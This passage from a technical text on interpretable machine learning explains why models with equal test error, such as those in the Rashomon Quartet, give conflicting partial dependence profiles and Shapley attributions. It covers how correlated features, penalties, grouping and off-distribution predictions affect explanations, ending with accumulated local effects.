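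| x₂ | Rises gently | Flat | Rises gently | Rises | Rises |
| x₃ | Flat | Flat | Falls slightly | Rises | Rises overall, but not steadily |

### Why each method produced its profiles

**The linear model.** In the tutorial's output, the weights, and so the slopes of the PD profiles, are 0.485 for x₁, 0.143 for x₂ and −0.031 for x₃. Measured from their height at zero, the profiles compare with the truth like this:

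| Feature value | x₁: truth | x₁: model | x₂: truth | x₂: model | x₃: truth | x₃: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.09 |

Up to a value of 2, this describes all three features well. Beyond that, the line for x₁ keeps rising where the true curve levels off. This error has little effect on accuracy because only about 4.5 per cent of cases lie past the point where the sine turns back.

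The weight for x₃ is negative because it compensates for too high a weight on x₁, a correlated feature. With unlimited data, least squares would give x₁, x₂ and x₃ weights of 0.441, 0.147 and 0. The fitted weight for x₁ is 0.044 too high and the one for x₃ is 0.031 too low, but x₁ and x₃ usually rise together, so the two errors largely cancel in the predictions. Together with a tiny error in the weight for x₂, they add about 0.0004 to the MSE, compared with about 0.003 if the features were uncorrelated. Because errors like these barely change the MSE, the weights are hard to estimate precisely from the data. The 95 per cent interval for the weight of x₃ runs from −0.09 to 0.03, so it does not support the conclusion that x₃ lowers the outcome.

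The decision tree grows greedily, taking the split that looks best at each step without regard to later ones. The first splits use x₁, which has the closest relation to the outcome, and after that x₂ adds little. Among cases with the same x₁, x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.44, and a change of that size moves the argument of the sine by less than 0.09. The tree therefore uses x₁ alone, so its profiles for x₂ and x₃ are both flat, which is correct only for x₃.

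The tree also overstates the effect of x₁. Each of its predictions is the average outcome of a group of real cases, and in real cases a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₂. The steps therefore approximate the average outcome at x₁ = v, which is 0.996 · sin(0.78v). At v = 1 this is 0.70, compared with 0.55 in the true profile. The difference is mostly the effect of x₂, which appears in the tree as an effect of x₁.

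**The random forest.** At each split, the forest draws one feature at random and must either split on it or not split at all. x₁ is therefore unavailable in two thirds of the draws. The other two features are good substitutes. The best possible function of x₃ alone would have an R² of 0.63, although x₃ has no effect of its own. As a result, the forest's profiles for all three features have similar shapes but different heights. Of the four models, only the forest has a steadily rising profile for x₃.

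**The neural network.** The network has 73 adjustable weights for three features and fits smooth curves, which suits a sine. The tutorial finds that its profile for x₁ follows the true shape best. Its profile for x₃ is the strangest of the twelve. About 160 of the 1,000 test cases have an x₁ below −1. To compute the profile at x₃ = 2, the analyst sets x₃ to 2 in these cases too, although that is more than six standard deviations from the value expected given x₁. The training data contain no similar cases, so they do not constrain the network's output there. Biecek and colleagues write that the network's coefficients "go crazy outside areas of high data density".

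The same differences appear in the attributions for a single case where all three features equal 1, a typical combination because they rise together. The Shapley attributions for f⋆, with the whole population as background, are 0.55 for x₁, 0.16 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. For the linear model they are about 0.48, 0.14 and −0.03. For the tree, x₁ receives the whole difference from the average prediction, and the other two features receive exactly zero.

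### Errors that recur and errors that do not

Molnar and colleagues split the expected squared error of a profile into two parts. The bias is the gap between the true profile and the average profile over many training sets, and the variance is the scatter around that average. The Quartet contains clear examples of both.

The slight fall for x₃ in the linear model comes from variance, since the weight could just as well be positive in a new sample. The forest's rise for x₃ comes mostly from bias, because the random draw of features would put x₃ into the trees whatever the sample. The linear model's straight line for x₁ also comes from bias, as does most of the tree's omission of x₂, since the early splits would nearly always use x₁. The odd shape of the network's profile for x₃ comes mainly from variance.

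Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found the same division in a simpler simulation. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and an irrelevant x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They drew 200 cases, fitted a model, and repeated this 100 times. Away from the data, the forests' average prediction depended on both x₁ and x₂, which is a bias. The neural networks' main problem there was that their predictions varied widely from one fit to the next.

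This affects how much an analyst can learn from an interval around a profile. An interval that reflects only which cases were averaged leaves out the variance from training, so Molnar and colleagues recommend refitting the model on many resampled training sets. Refitting would show that the network's profile for x₃ is unstable, but it would not reveal the problem with the forest's profile, which would rise every time.

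Whether the forest is wrong about x₃ also depends on the question. The true profile is flat in the marginal version, which breaks the link between x₃ and the other features. The conditional version averages the outcome over cases that have x₃ = v, which gives 0.95 · sin(0.72v), or 0.63 at v = 1. A high x₃ therefore indicates a high outcome, even though changing x₃ alone would not change the outcome. The forest's profile is misleading for someone who wants to know the effect of changing x₃ alone.

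### A tie below the best attainable accuracy

None of the four models is close to the best possible. The argument of the sine, 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂, has a variance of

s² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.616

and the sine of a normal variable with mean zero has a variance of (1 − e^(−2s²))/2, which is 0.354. With the noise, the outcome has a variance of 0.465. The best attainable R² is therefore 0.354/0.465, or 0.76, and the four models reach 0.73. Their MSE of 0.125 exceeds the noise variance of 0.111 by about 0.014.

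That figure for the excess error is an estimate from one test sample, and it is probably too low. For linear models in these features, we can calculate the minimum excess error exactly. The best linear predictor is f⋆'s argument multiplied by e^(−s²/2) = 0.735. It explains 0.735² × 0.616 = 0.333 of the variance, which leaves an excess error of 0.021. The expected MSE of a linear model is therefore at least 0.133. The measured 0.125 is about 1.3 standard errors lower, so these 1,000 test cases happen to be slightly easier than average. The other three models tied with the linear one on the same cases, so their excess errors are probably nearer to 0.02 as well. By the 2r bound, the predictions of two models with an excess error of 0.021 can have a root mean square difference of up to 0.29.

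In spite of this freedom, the four sets of residuals must be strongly correlated, because every model misses the same noise. For two models with equal MSE and residuals that average zero, the correlation is

correlation = 1 − d² / (2 · MSE)

where d is the root mean square difference between their predictions. With an excess error of 0.021, it cannot fall below 0.68, and it is 0.84 if the two models' deviations from f⋆ are unrelated. A scatter plot of one model's residuals against another's would therefore suggest that the models are nearly alike. Most of that likeness is noise, and their profiles still differ.

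The test set cannot rank the models either. With 1,000 cases, the 95 per cent interval for each RMSE is more than a hundred times as wide as the largest difference between any two models' RMSEs (0.0002).

A model more accurate than these four would not necessarily give a correct explanation. The curve 0.996 · sin(0.78x₁) has an expected MSE of 0.116 and an R² of 0.75, better than all four models, although it omits x₂. The function sin(0.6x₁ + 0.2x₃), which uses the irrelevant feature x₃ in place of the relevant x₂, also has an expected MSE of 0.116. Both functions predict better than the linear model but describe the effect of x₂ less accurately.

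### How Biecek and colleagues engineered the tie

Biecek and colleagues produced the tie deliberately. They listed how each kind of model should respond to each property of the data, then balanced these properties against each other. A stronger curve raises the linear model's error, but a flexible network can fit the curve. Normally distributed features have few extreme values, which limits this increase in the linear model's error. When several features are highly correlated, a tree will probably use only one of them, while a forest will probably use them all in similar ways.

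They adjusted the data's parameters by hand, including the correlation, and looked for reasonably round values. After a few dozen attempts, the MSEs agreed to the second decimal place. To get agreement to the third and near-agreement to the fourth, they tried about a thousand random seeds for the training data and kept the one that gave the closest match. They did not select the test set this way.

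The match in the last digits of the MSEs is therefore a product of the search. If the predictions of two of the models typically differ by 0.15, the difference between their MSEs on a fresh test set of 1,000 cases would have a standard error of about 0.003, some twenty times the largest gap in the published results. The models would probably still look equally good to an analyst, but their MSEs would no longer agree to three decimal places.

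### Whether the example is too contrived

A search over a thousand attempts produced the close tie in error, but the conflict between the explanations does not depend on that search. The tree omits x₂ and the forest uses x₃ because of how these methods work on correlated features, and most other seeds would show the same behaviour. Hooker and Mentch saw a forest respond to an irrelevant feature on average over 100 random datasets, without searching for a special one. The problem also arises in ordinary modelling without a tie to the fourth decimal place, because test sets rarely separate models whose errors differ in the third.

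A better objection is that the models could be more accurate. The tree can have at most eight final groups, the linear model cannot fit curves, and nobody tuned the network for the best possible accuracy. A careful analyst would try other settings, might well find a model with an R² of 0.75, and would then have no reason to keep these four. The objection is fair. The example compares mediocre models with equal error, so it does not show that models at the optimum conflict. In this dataset they could not conflict much where there are data, since a model with almost no excess error must predict almost the same values as f⋆. But the one-feature curve shows that even a model with only 0.005 of excess error can be wrong about x₂.

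The Quartet disproves the general claim that models with equal error on a large test set must agree on which features matter, and a contrived counterexample does this as well as a natural one. Because we know the formula, we can also see which profiles are wrong and why, which no real dataset allows. Statisticians often construct data for such purposes. D'Agostino McGowan's package includes four datasets in which the outcome rises by 1 per unit of an exposure. Adjusting for a third variable changes this slope to 0.55, 0.50, 0 or 0.88, depending on the dataset, and we can decide whether to adjust only if we know how the data arose.

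A constructed example cannot establish how common such conflicts are. The features in the Quartet are few and very strongly correlated, and each model comes from a different family chosen for its particular weakness. The example also does not show that conflicts require correlated features, since the Rashomon couple has only one feature. Biecek writes that similar difficulties arise with real data and points to models of Covid-19 mortality. *Position* (2024), a paper on the aims of explainable AI, illustrates the same effect with PD profiles for several models of Covid-19 data, but a few plots from one disease do not establish how common it is either. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) compared the profiles of near-optimal models on 35 regression datasets that were not built to produce a tie.

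## Correlated features and how credit moves between them

The linear model in the Rashomon Quartet shifted some weight from x₃ to x₁ with little loss of accuracy. A short calculation shows how large such shifts between correlated features can be in linear models.

### All the credit to one feature or to the other

Suppose the outcome is y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, and the noise has a variance of 1. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is c. The best model, x₁ + x₂, has an MSE of 1. Now take two models that each use only one feature, 2x₁ and 2x₂. The first has an error of x₂ − x₁ + noise and the second an error of x₁ − x₂ + noise, so both have

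MSE = 1 + 2(1 − c)

Both models have a mean squared error of 3 if the features are uncorrelated, 1.2 if their correlation c is 0.9, and 1.02 if c is 0.99. The partial dependence profile for x₁ has a slope of 2 in the first model and 0 in the second. When both features equal 1, the first model's Shapley attributions are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the second model's are the reverse.

The two models are mirror images around x₁ + x₂, so they are as far apart as the 2r bound allows. Their explanations are completely reversed, yet at c = 0.99 their predictions differ by a root mean square of only 0.28, compared with a standard deviation of 2 for the predictions themselves.

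### The ellipsoid of good weights

These two models are extreme cases, and many others lie between and around them. Write w⋆ for the least-squares weights and u for the amounts by which another linear model's weights differ from them. Least-squares residuals have an average product of zero with every feature, so the cross term vanishes, as it did in the derivation of the excess error:

MSE = lowest MSE + average of (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …)² = lowest MSE + uᵀAu

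Here A is the matrix of average products of the features, with a constant column for the intercept. The equation holds whether or not the true relation is linear, as long as "lowest" means the lowest among linear models. The Rashomon set with a tolerance of ε therefore contains exactly the weights for which

uᵀAu ≤ ε

With two weights this is an ellipse centred on w⋆, and with more weights an ellipsoid. In the example the condition is u₁² + 2c·u₁u₂ + u₂² ≤ ε, which we can rewrite in terms of the sum and the difference of the two changes:

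(1 + c)/2 · (u₁ + u₂)² + (1 − c)/2 · (u₁ − u₂)² ≤ ε

When c is close to 1, the second coefficient is close to zero, so the difference between the weights can be large without much effect on the error, but their sum cannot.

Laberge and colleagues give the largest and smallest values that any linear quantity aᵀw takes over such a set:

aᵀw⋆ ± √(ε · aᵀA⁻¹a)

This follows from stretching the coordinates until the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius √ε. The quantity is still linear in the new coordinates, so it is largest at the point of the ball furthest in the direction of steepest increase, and smallest at the opposite point. Converting back to the original weights gives the term under the root.

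With a = (1, 0) the formula gives the range of the first weight, with (1, 1) the range of the sum, and with (1, −1) the range of the difference. At a tolerance of 0.05 these are:

| Correlation | Weight of x₁ | Sum of the weights | Difference between the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ± 0.22 | 2 ± 0.32 | 0 ± 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1 ± 0.51 | 2 ± 0.23 | 0 ± 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1 ± 1.59 | 2 ± 0.22 | 0 ± 3.16 |

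At c = 0.99, even the sign of the first weight is uncertain. The model −0.59x₁ + 2.57x₂ has an MSE of only 1.05, but its prediction falls as x₁ rises with x₂ held fixed. Among models with an MSE of at most 1.05, the first weight can have either sign once the correlation exceeds about 0.975.

For a single weight, the formula simplifies to

range = ± √ε / (standard deviation of the part of the feature that the others cannot reproduce)

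where "reproduce" means predict with a linear function. If a model changes the weight of x₁ and the other weights compensate as well as they can, only this unique part of x₁ still affects the predictions. At c = 0.9 the unique part has a standard deviation of 0.44, and at c = 0.99 only 0.14.

The Quartet's features are pairwise correlated at 0.9, and the part of each that the other two don't linearly predict has a standard deviation of 0.38. Among all linear models whose MSE is within 0.005 (about 4 per cent) of the best linear model's, the weight of x₂ ranges from −0.04 to 0.33 and the weight of the irrelevant x₃ from −0.18 to 0.18, while the sum of all three weights stays between 0.51 and 0.66.

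### Whether more data would settle the division

Least squares has a single best solution whenever c is below 1, and using that solution works if there is enough data. The standard error of a least-squares weight is the standard deviation of the noise divided by √n and by the standard deviation of the feature's unique part. In the example, the range at a tolerance of 0.05 is therefore the same as a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 77 cases. With 7,700 cases, the interval for the weight of x₁ at c = 0.99 shrinks from ±1.59 to ±0.16.

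In *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, Vanhove (2021) argues that collinearity, where some features are close to linear functions of others, is not a statistical problem. He simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases from the equation 0.4x₁ + 1.9x₂ + noise, once with uncorrelated features and once with a correlation of 0.98. The estimates of the first weight were right on average both times. With correlated features, they varied about five times as much and often had the wrong sign, but the confidence intervals widened to match. In one sample with correlated features, the two features together clearly predicted the outcome (p = 0.001), although neither weight differed significantly from zero.

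This defence relies on intervals that most machine learning models do not provide. An analyst who reads a single attribution from a boosted model sees one way to divide the credit and no sign that others fit equally well. The defence also fails when the correlation is perfect. Age-period-cohort analysis, for example, tries to separate the effects of a person's age, the calendar year and the year of birth on an outcome such as disease. Birth year equals calendar year minus age. Adding any number k to the slopes for age and birth year and subtracting it from the slope for calendar year therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, however many people are in the data.

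### From weights to attributions

The closed form applies to Shapley attributions as well as weights. In an additive model, each one-feature function is often a weighted sum of fixed curves, such as splines. A feature's Shapley attribution is then the same weighted sum, with each curve's average over the background subtracted. Laberge and colleagues point out that this makes the attribution linear in the weights, so the same formula gives its range over all good models. The formula also gives the range of a PD profile's height at any value, and of the difference between its heights at two values.

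For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 2, the attribution of x₁ is twice its weight. It is 2 ± 1.03 at c = 0.9 and 2 ± 3.17 at c = 0.99, but the two attributions together stay within 4 ± 0.46 and 4 ± 0.45. (Later work builds statements on which all good models agree from such ranges.)

Shapley attributions are linear in the model, so the formula also works for a regression with fixed interaction terms such as x₁ · x₂. It does not work for trees or neural networks, because their predictions are not linear in their parameters and the set of good models is not an ellipsoid.

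### Credit under the conditional version

These attributions use the marginal version, in which a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero credit. The conditional version can give such a feature credit because it helps predict the feature the model does use. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) examines this effect in linear models with normally distributed features.

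Take the model 2x₁ again, with normal features. When only x₂ is known, the expected value of x₁ is c·x₂, so the expected prediction is 2c·x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = 2x₁ − c·x₂ and φ₂ = c·x₂

When both features equal 1 and c = 0.9, x₁ receives 1.1 and x₂ receives 0.9 in the model 2x₁. In the model 2x₂, the numbers swap. The conflict shrinks from 2 against 0 to 1.1 against 0.9, but only because the unused feature now gets nearly half the credit in each model. At perfect correlation, each feature gets exactly 1 in both models. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of the Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor for perfectly correlated features, so a Shapley value means little unless the analyst states which version it is.

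The right version depends on the question, as in the Quartet. But the conditional version does not settle which feature ranks first, because the order of the features still reverses between the two models.

### Credit for a group

The data determine the sum of the two weights well, so an analyst can report the sum without saying how it divides between the features. Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proves that correlation makes this kind of estimate more precise. For q standardised features, the variance of their estimated average effect falls from σ²/q when they are uncorrelated towards σ²/q² as their correlations approach 1. This is why the range of the sum narrows from ±0.32 to ±0.22 in the table above.

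Tsao's example is a classic dataset on the heat given off by 13 samples of cement. Two of the four compounds, tricalcium silicate and dicalcium silicate, have a correlation of −0.97, and the other two have one of −0.82. Tsao reversed the sign of one compound in each pair to make the correlations positive, and then estimated these standardised effects:

| Effect | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
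| Tricalcium aluminate | 31.6 | 14.3 |
| Tetracalcium alumino ferrite, sign reversed | −2.3 | 15.8 |
| Average of these two | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| Tricalcium silicate | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Dicalcium silicate, sign reversed | 8.4 | 38.8 |
| Average of these two | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The averages are about ten to twenty-five times as precise as the single effects. Other combinations quickly lose precision; for example, weighting the first pair 45 to 55 instead of equally raises the standard error from 1.5 to 2.6. The result also requires the group to be at most weakly correlated with the features outside it.

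The same idea works for Shapley attributions. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) treat groups of features as the players, so that the features in a group become known together. With 50 features in 5 groups, this reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than ten trillion. They use the conditional version and prove that a group's attribution equals the sum of its members' attributions if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In their simulations with linear models, the group's attribution and the sum diverged as the correlation between groups grew. In the marginal version, additivity alone makes them equal, because each feature gets the same credit whatever order the features become known in.

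The method was applied to a random forest that predicts car insurance claims from 23 features in three groups. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, the personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim, while the track record and, to some extent, the car raised it.

A grouped PD profile is harder to draw because a group has no single value for the horizontal axis. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) copy all of a group's values from one real case into every row, average the predictions, and repeat this for each case. They plot each average against a weighted sum of the group's features. Using values from a real case preserves the correlations within the group. But cases with the same weighted sum can have different average predictions, so the plot is a cloud of points, not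 a curve.

### What grouping loses

Grouping features hides how credit is divided among them. The insurance attributions, for example, don't show whether the doctor's age, income or job lowered the predicted risk. A group that contains every feature explains nothing. In the example of the four flats, rooms and grade have a correlation of 0.89, but grouping them leaves only the gap between each flat's predicted rent and the average.

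Summing the weights of correlated features loses more important information when the features have opposite effects. Suppose the truth is x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂, with c = 0.9. At a tolerance of 0.05, the sum of the weights is 0 ± 0.23, so the group seems to have no effect. But leaving out both features would raise the MSE from 1 to 1.2. The difference between the weights matters here, and the data determine its sign, because it is 2 ± 1.

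*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) defines a group's importance as the average absolute value of its members' combined contribution. In a simulation with a million cases, two highly correlated features had opposing effects that offset each other, so the group was less important than either feature alone. The paper gives the example of a disease whose risk rises with age but falls with a medication that older patients take more of. An analyst who reports a group's importance this way should therefore also check how much worse a model without the group predicts.

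The analyst must also choose the groups. Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for this and suggest comparing several groupings. Groups can substitute for one another, just as features can. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features in which the second group was almost a copy of the first. Shuffling either of these two raised a fitted model's error by about 2.6, compared with 1.75 for the third. But leaving out either one and refitting the model barely changed the error, while leaving out the third raised it by about 1.0. When they built models by adding the best group first, they started with the first group in 46 of 100 subsamples and with its near-copy in the other 54.

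Grouping also doesn't remove a bias that the model already has. In another of their simulations, three groups of features influenced the outcome equally but differed in how strongly the features within each group were correlated. A random forest relied far more on the group with the strongest internal correlation. The group with the weakest got, on average, less than half as much importance under the measures based on shuffling.

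### Dropping a feature

Many analysts avoid the problem by removing one of two correlated features before they fit the model. If they drop x₂ from the original example at c = 0.9, the best remaining model is 1.9x₁, with an MSE of 1.19. At a tolerance of 0.05 above this minimum, the weight of x₁ is 1.9 ± 0.22. The weight looks much more certain than before, but the range excludes the true weight of 1. Dropping x₁ instead gives 1.9x₂ with the same MSE, so whichever feature the analyst keeps receives the credit.

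The weight of 1.9 is correct if x₂ is not held fixed. Cases whose x₁ is higher by 1 have outcomes that are 1.9 higher on average, because their x₂ is usually higher too. Vanhove makes this point with a model that predicts reading scores in a foreign language from grammar and vocabulary tests. When the model includes both tests, the grammar weight describes the difference between learners who have the same vocabulary score, but when the vocabulary test is left out, it describes the difference between learners regardless of their vocabulary. The right comparison depends on the research question, not on the correlation between the features.

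In their study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues also dropped one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, because they suspected that good models would otherwise rely on different subsets of correlated features. The ranges they report therefore cover only models of the 15 remaining features and leave out disagreement about the dropped ones. Checking pairs can also miss collinearity among many features. For example, the sum of ten independent features with equal variances has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of them, even though the ten together determine it exactly.

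*Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) proposes keeping or removing such features only as a unit, and making predictions only for cases in which their usual relation holds. (Predictions for cases that break the relation raise a separate problem.)

### Penalties on the weights

Ridge regression keeps all the features but adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the MSE. If w₁ + w₂ = 2, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal (1² + 1² = 2, compared with 2² + 0² = 4 when one feature gets all the weight). When the data barely distinguish the possible divisions, ridge therefore splits the weight almost equally.

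With unlimited data, c = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the ridge weights for two different truths are:

| Truth | Ridge weight of x₁ | Ridge weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2x₁ | 1.04 | 0.86 |

The two results are almost the same, although x₂ has no effect in the second truth. When Vanhove fitted ridge regressions to his simulated samples, the weaker feature's weight also moved away from zero and the stronger one's moved towards it. In the age-period-cohort problem, penalising the three slopes equally turns a pure age effect of 1 into slopes of 0.67 for age, 0.33 for calendar year and −0.33 for birth year. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) notes that the intrinsic estimator, a well-known method in that field, gives similar results to ridge regression because it too selects the smallest set of effects that fits.

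*Elliptical Insights* (2013) describes how to get the ridge weights from ordinary least squares by adding fictitious cases to the data, with uncorrelated features and an outcome of zero. The features vary separately in these cases, unlike in the real data, but the outcomes are made up.

A penalty also makes the Rashomon set look smaller. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the set for ridge regression is again an ellipsoid, centred on the ridge weights. If the tolerance of 0.05 applies to the MSE plus the penalty, the range for the weight on x₁ under the first truth shrinks from 1 ± 1.59 to 0.95 ± 0.49, and the weight appears to be positive. But the model −0.59x₁ + 2.57x₂ still has an MSE of 1.05, so it fits the data within the tolerance and only the penalty excludes it.

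Ridge regression still gives more stable weights and often better predictions. Dividing credit equally between two features is sensible if the analyst knows that they measure the same thing, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, and the explanation depends on it.

The lasso instead penalises the sum of the absolute weights. If a total weight of 2 is split between two features, this sum is 2 for every non-negative split, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them, and chance variation in the sample determines the split. According to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019), the lasso tends to keep one of several highly correlated features fairly arbitrarily, and a small change in the training data can lead it to keep another. The elastic net combines both penalties and, according to *lassopack* (2019), retains or drops correlated features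 jointly.

Other learning methods divide credit differently. Bosschieter and colleagues use explainable boosting machines, which are additive models designed to split the shared signal of highly correlated features evenly. When they included two identical copies of a feature, each copy received half of the effect. In ordinary gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree happens to split on gets most of the shared signal, leaving little for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) derives from a simplified model of this process that the first feature gets 1/(1 − c²) times the credit of an equally relevant second one, or about five times as much at c = 0.9.

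When equally good models disagree about which of two correlated features matters more, no ranking of those features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. If one model relies more on x₁ and another more on x₂, a fixed ranking contradicts one of the models, and a ranking that follows each model changes when the model does. Leaving the two features tied avoids both problems, but the ranking is then incomplete.

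York (2012), quoted by Vanhove, writes that "no statistical procedure can actually produce more information than exists in the data". York lists three remedies that do add information, each of which changes one term in the standard error of a weight. Adding other features that explain part of the outcome reduces the noise, collecting more data increases n, and finding or creating cases in which the correlated features vary separately increases their unique parts. The third remedy can be far more efficient. If an experimenter replaces 5 per cent of the cases at c = 0.99 with cases in which x₁ and x₂ are independent, the correlation falls to 0.94 and the range for the weight of x₁ shrinks from ±1.59 to ±0.66. Narrowing a confidence interval by the same proportion with more data of the original kind would take almost six times as many cases.

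## Predictions for feature combinations that do not occur in the data

When the data contain no cases in which correlated features vary separately, some explanations rely on the model's predictions for unobserved combinations. Model A's partial dependence (PD) profile for rooms averages 16 predictions, eight of which are for small flats in good districts and large flats in poor ones, which do not occur in the data. The marginal Shapley attribution has the same problem, because it combines some of a case's own values with values from other cases. The test error does not constrain a model's predictions for such combinations.

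Some combinations are impossible, not just rare. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. An analyst who shuffles the pregnancy column to measure its importance gets predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives an example from models that infer an atmosphere's composition from its spectrum. A very high value at 4.3 micrometres occurs only when the values at 4.2 and 4.4 are high too, so changing one value alone gives a spectrum that no atmosphere produces.

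### How far two PD profiles can differ

Let D(v) be the difference between two models' PD profiles for x₁ at the value v, and let c stand for the other features:

D(v) = ∫ [f(v, c) − g(v, c)] p(c) dc

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Averaging over the values of x₁ therefore gives

∫ D(v)² p₁(v) dv ≤ ∫∫ [f(v, c) − g(v, c)]² p₁(v) p(c) dv dc

The right side is a mean squared difference between predictions, but in an artificial population where x₁ is independent of the other features. If x₁ really is independent of them, the right side is d², and the earlier limit of 2r applies. Otherwise, multiply and divide by the true joint density p(v, c):

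∫ D(v)² p₁(v) dv ≤ max [ p₁(v) p(c) / p(v, c) ] · d²

The ratio in brackets is how often the PD calculation uses a combination divided by how often that combination occurs. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each split evenly and agree in 90 per cent of cases. Each of the two mismatched combinations occurs in 5 per cent of cases but makes up 25 per cent of the PD calculation, so the largest ratio is 5. The root mean square difference between the profiles can then be at most 2r · √5, or about 4.5r, instead of 2r.

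For normal features with any nonzero correlation, the ratio has no upper limit, so the bound is infinite. With two standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9, for example, the ratio is 0.27 at (1, 1), about 3,500 at (1, −1) and nearly 2 quadrillion at (2, −2).

An infinite bound allows two profiles to be far apart but does not guarantee that they are. At a correlation of 0.9, only about one case in seven million has x₁ above 1 and x₂ below −1. Suppose two models differ by 10 in that region and are identical everywhere else. Their predictions have a root mean square difference of less than 0.004, and a test set of 1,000 cases has about one chance in 7,000 of containing a case on which they differ. But when the analyst sets x₁ to any value above 1, the 16 per cent of rows with x₂ below −1 move into the region, so the two profiles differ by 1.6 at that value.

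In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for marginal Shapley attributions. When a ratio of this kind is unbounded, the attributions of two models can differ by any multiple of the difference between their predictions. In one of their examples, two features each equal a shared standard normal variable plus a little noise of their own. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the model is 10(x₁ − x₂), and its predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14. But when both features are about 1, their marginal attributions are about +10 and −10.

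### How models behave away from the data

A model's prediction for an off-distribution input depends on the learning method. Hooker and Mentch explain why the forests in their simulation responded to the irrelevant feature x₂. Hardly any training cases lie near an input with a high x₁ and a low x₂. A tree's final group for such an input is a rectangle that stretches from this nearly empty corner to either the cases where both features are high or the cases where both are low. Some trees therefore predict a high value and others a low one, depending on which feature they split on, and the average over many trees depends on x₂.

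This also distorts permutation importance, the increase in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's column. In a simulation with ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9, random forests and neural networks gave the correlated pair a higher importance than three other features with the same true weight. The pair often ranked above a feature with a weight 20 per cent larger. Linear models fitted to the same data kept the right order. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to behave differently where there are no data.

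Even accurate models can have this problem. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 cases close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and fitted a small neural network. The best attainable R² was 0.972, and the network's cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975. Apley repeated this with 50 fresh datasets. The networks predicted about as well as any model could, but many of their partial dependence (PD) profiles were too inaccurate to be useful.

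Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a model its PD profiles preserve. They centred each profile at zero, added up its values for all of a case's features, added a constant, and checked how well the sum reproduced the model's own predictions on new data. At a correlation of 0.85, the results for four kinds of model were:

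| Model | R² of the summed profiles |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.905 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.885 |
| Support vector machine | 0.623 |
| Neural network | 0.541 |

A tree can't predict a value outside the range of the outcomes it was trained on, whereas a neural network or a smooth support vector machine can continue a trend far beyond the data. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that this explains the gap, but they did not test it. A high score also doesn't show that a forest's profiles describe the world correctly, since the score only measures how closely they match the forest. For example, the forest's profile in the Rashomon Quartet rose steadily for a feature that has no effect.

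### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative profile that stays close to the data. An ALE profile adds up small changes in the prediction, each averaged only over cases that have about the right value of the feature:

ALE(v) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z ] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest observed value up to v, and the constant centres the profile at zero. To estimate it, the analyst:

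1. divides the range of x₁ into intervals with about equally many cases,
2. sets x₁ to the upper and then the lower end of the interval for each case in it, keeps the other features as they are, and subtracts the second prediction from the first,
3. averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

This takes two predictions per case, however many intervals there are. A PD profile at 50 values takes 50 predictions per case.

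For rooms in Model A, the intervals run from one room to two, two to three, and three to four. Flat 2 falls in the first interval and has a grade of 0, so an extra room adds 2. Flats 3 and 4 fall in the other two and have a grade of 2, so an extra room adds 4. The ALE profile rises by 2, 4 and 4, while the PD profile rises by 3 in each interval.

Averaging the predictions of cases with x₁ close to v is simpler and also stays near the data, but Apley shows that it mixes the effects of correlated features. If the model is x₁ + x₂² and the features are correlated, cases with different values of x₁ also have different values of x₂, so the profile for x₁ includes the effect of x₂. An ALE profile subtracts two predictions for each case, and x₂² cancels because both predictions use the same x₂. In all 50 of Apley's simulations with neural networks, the ALE profiles were close to the true effects.

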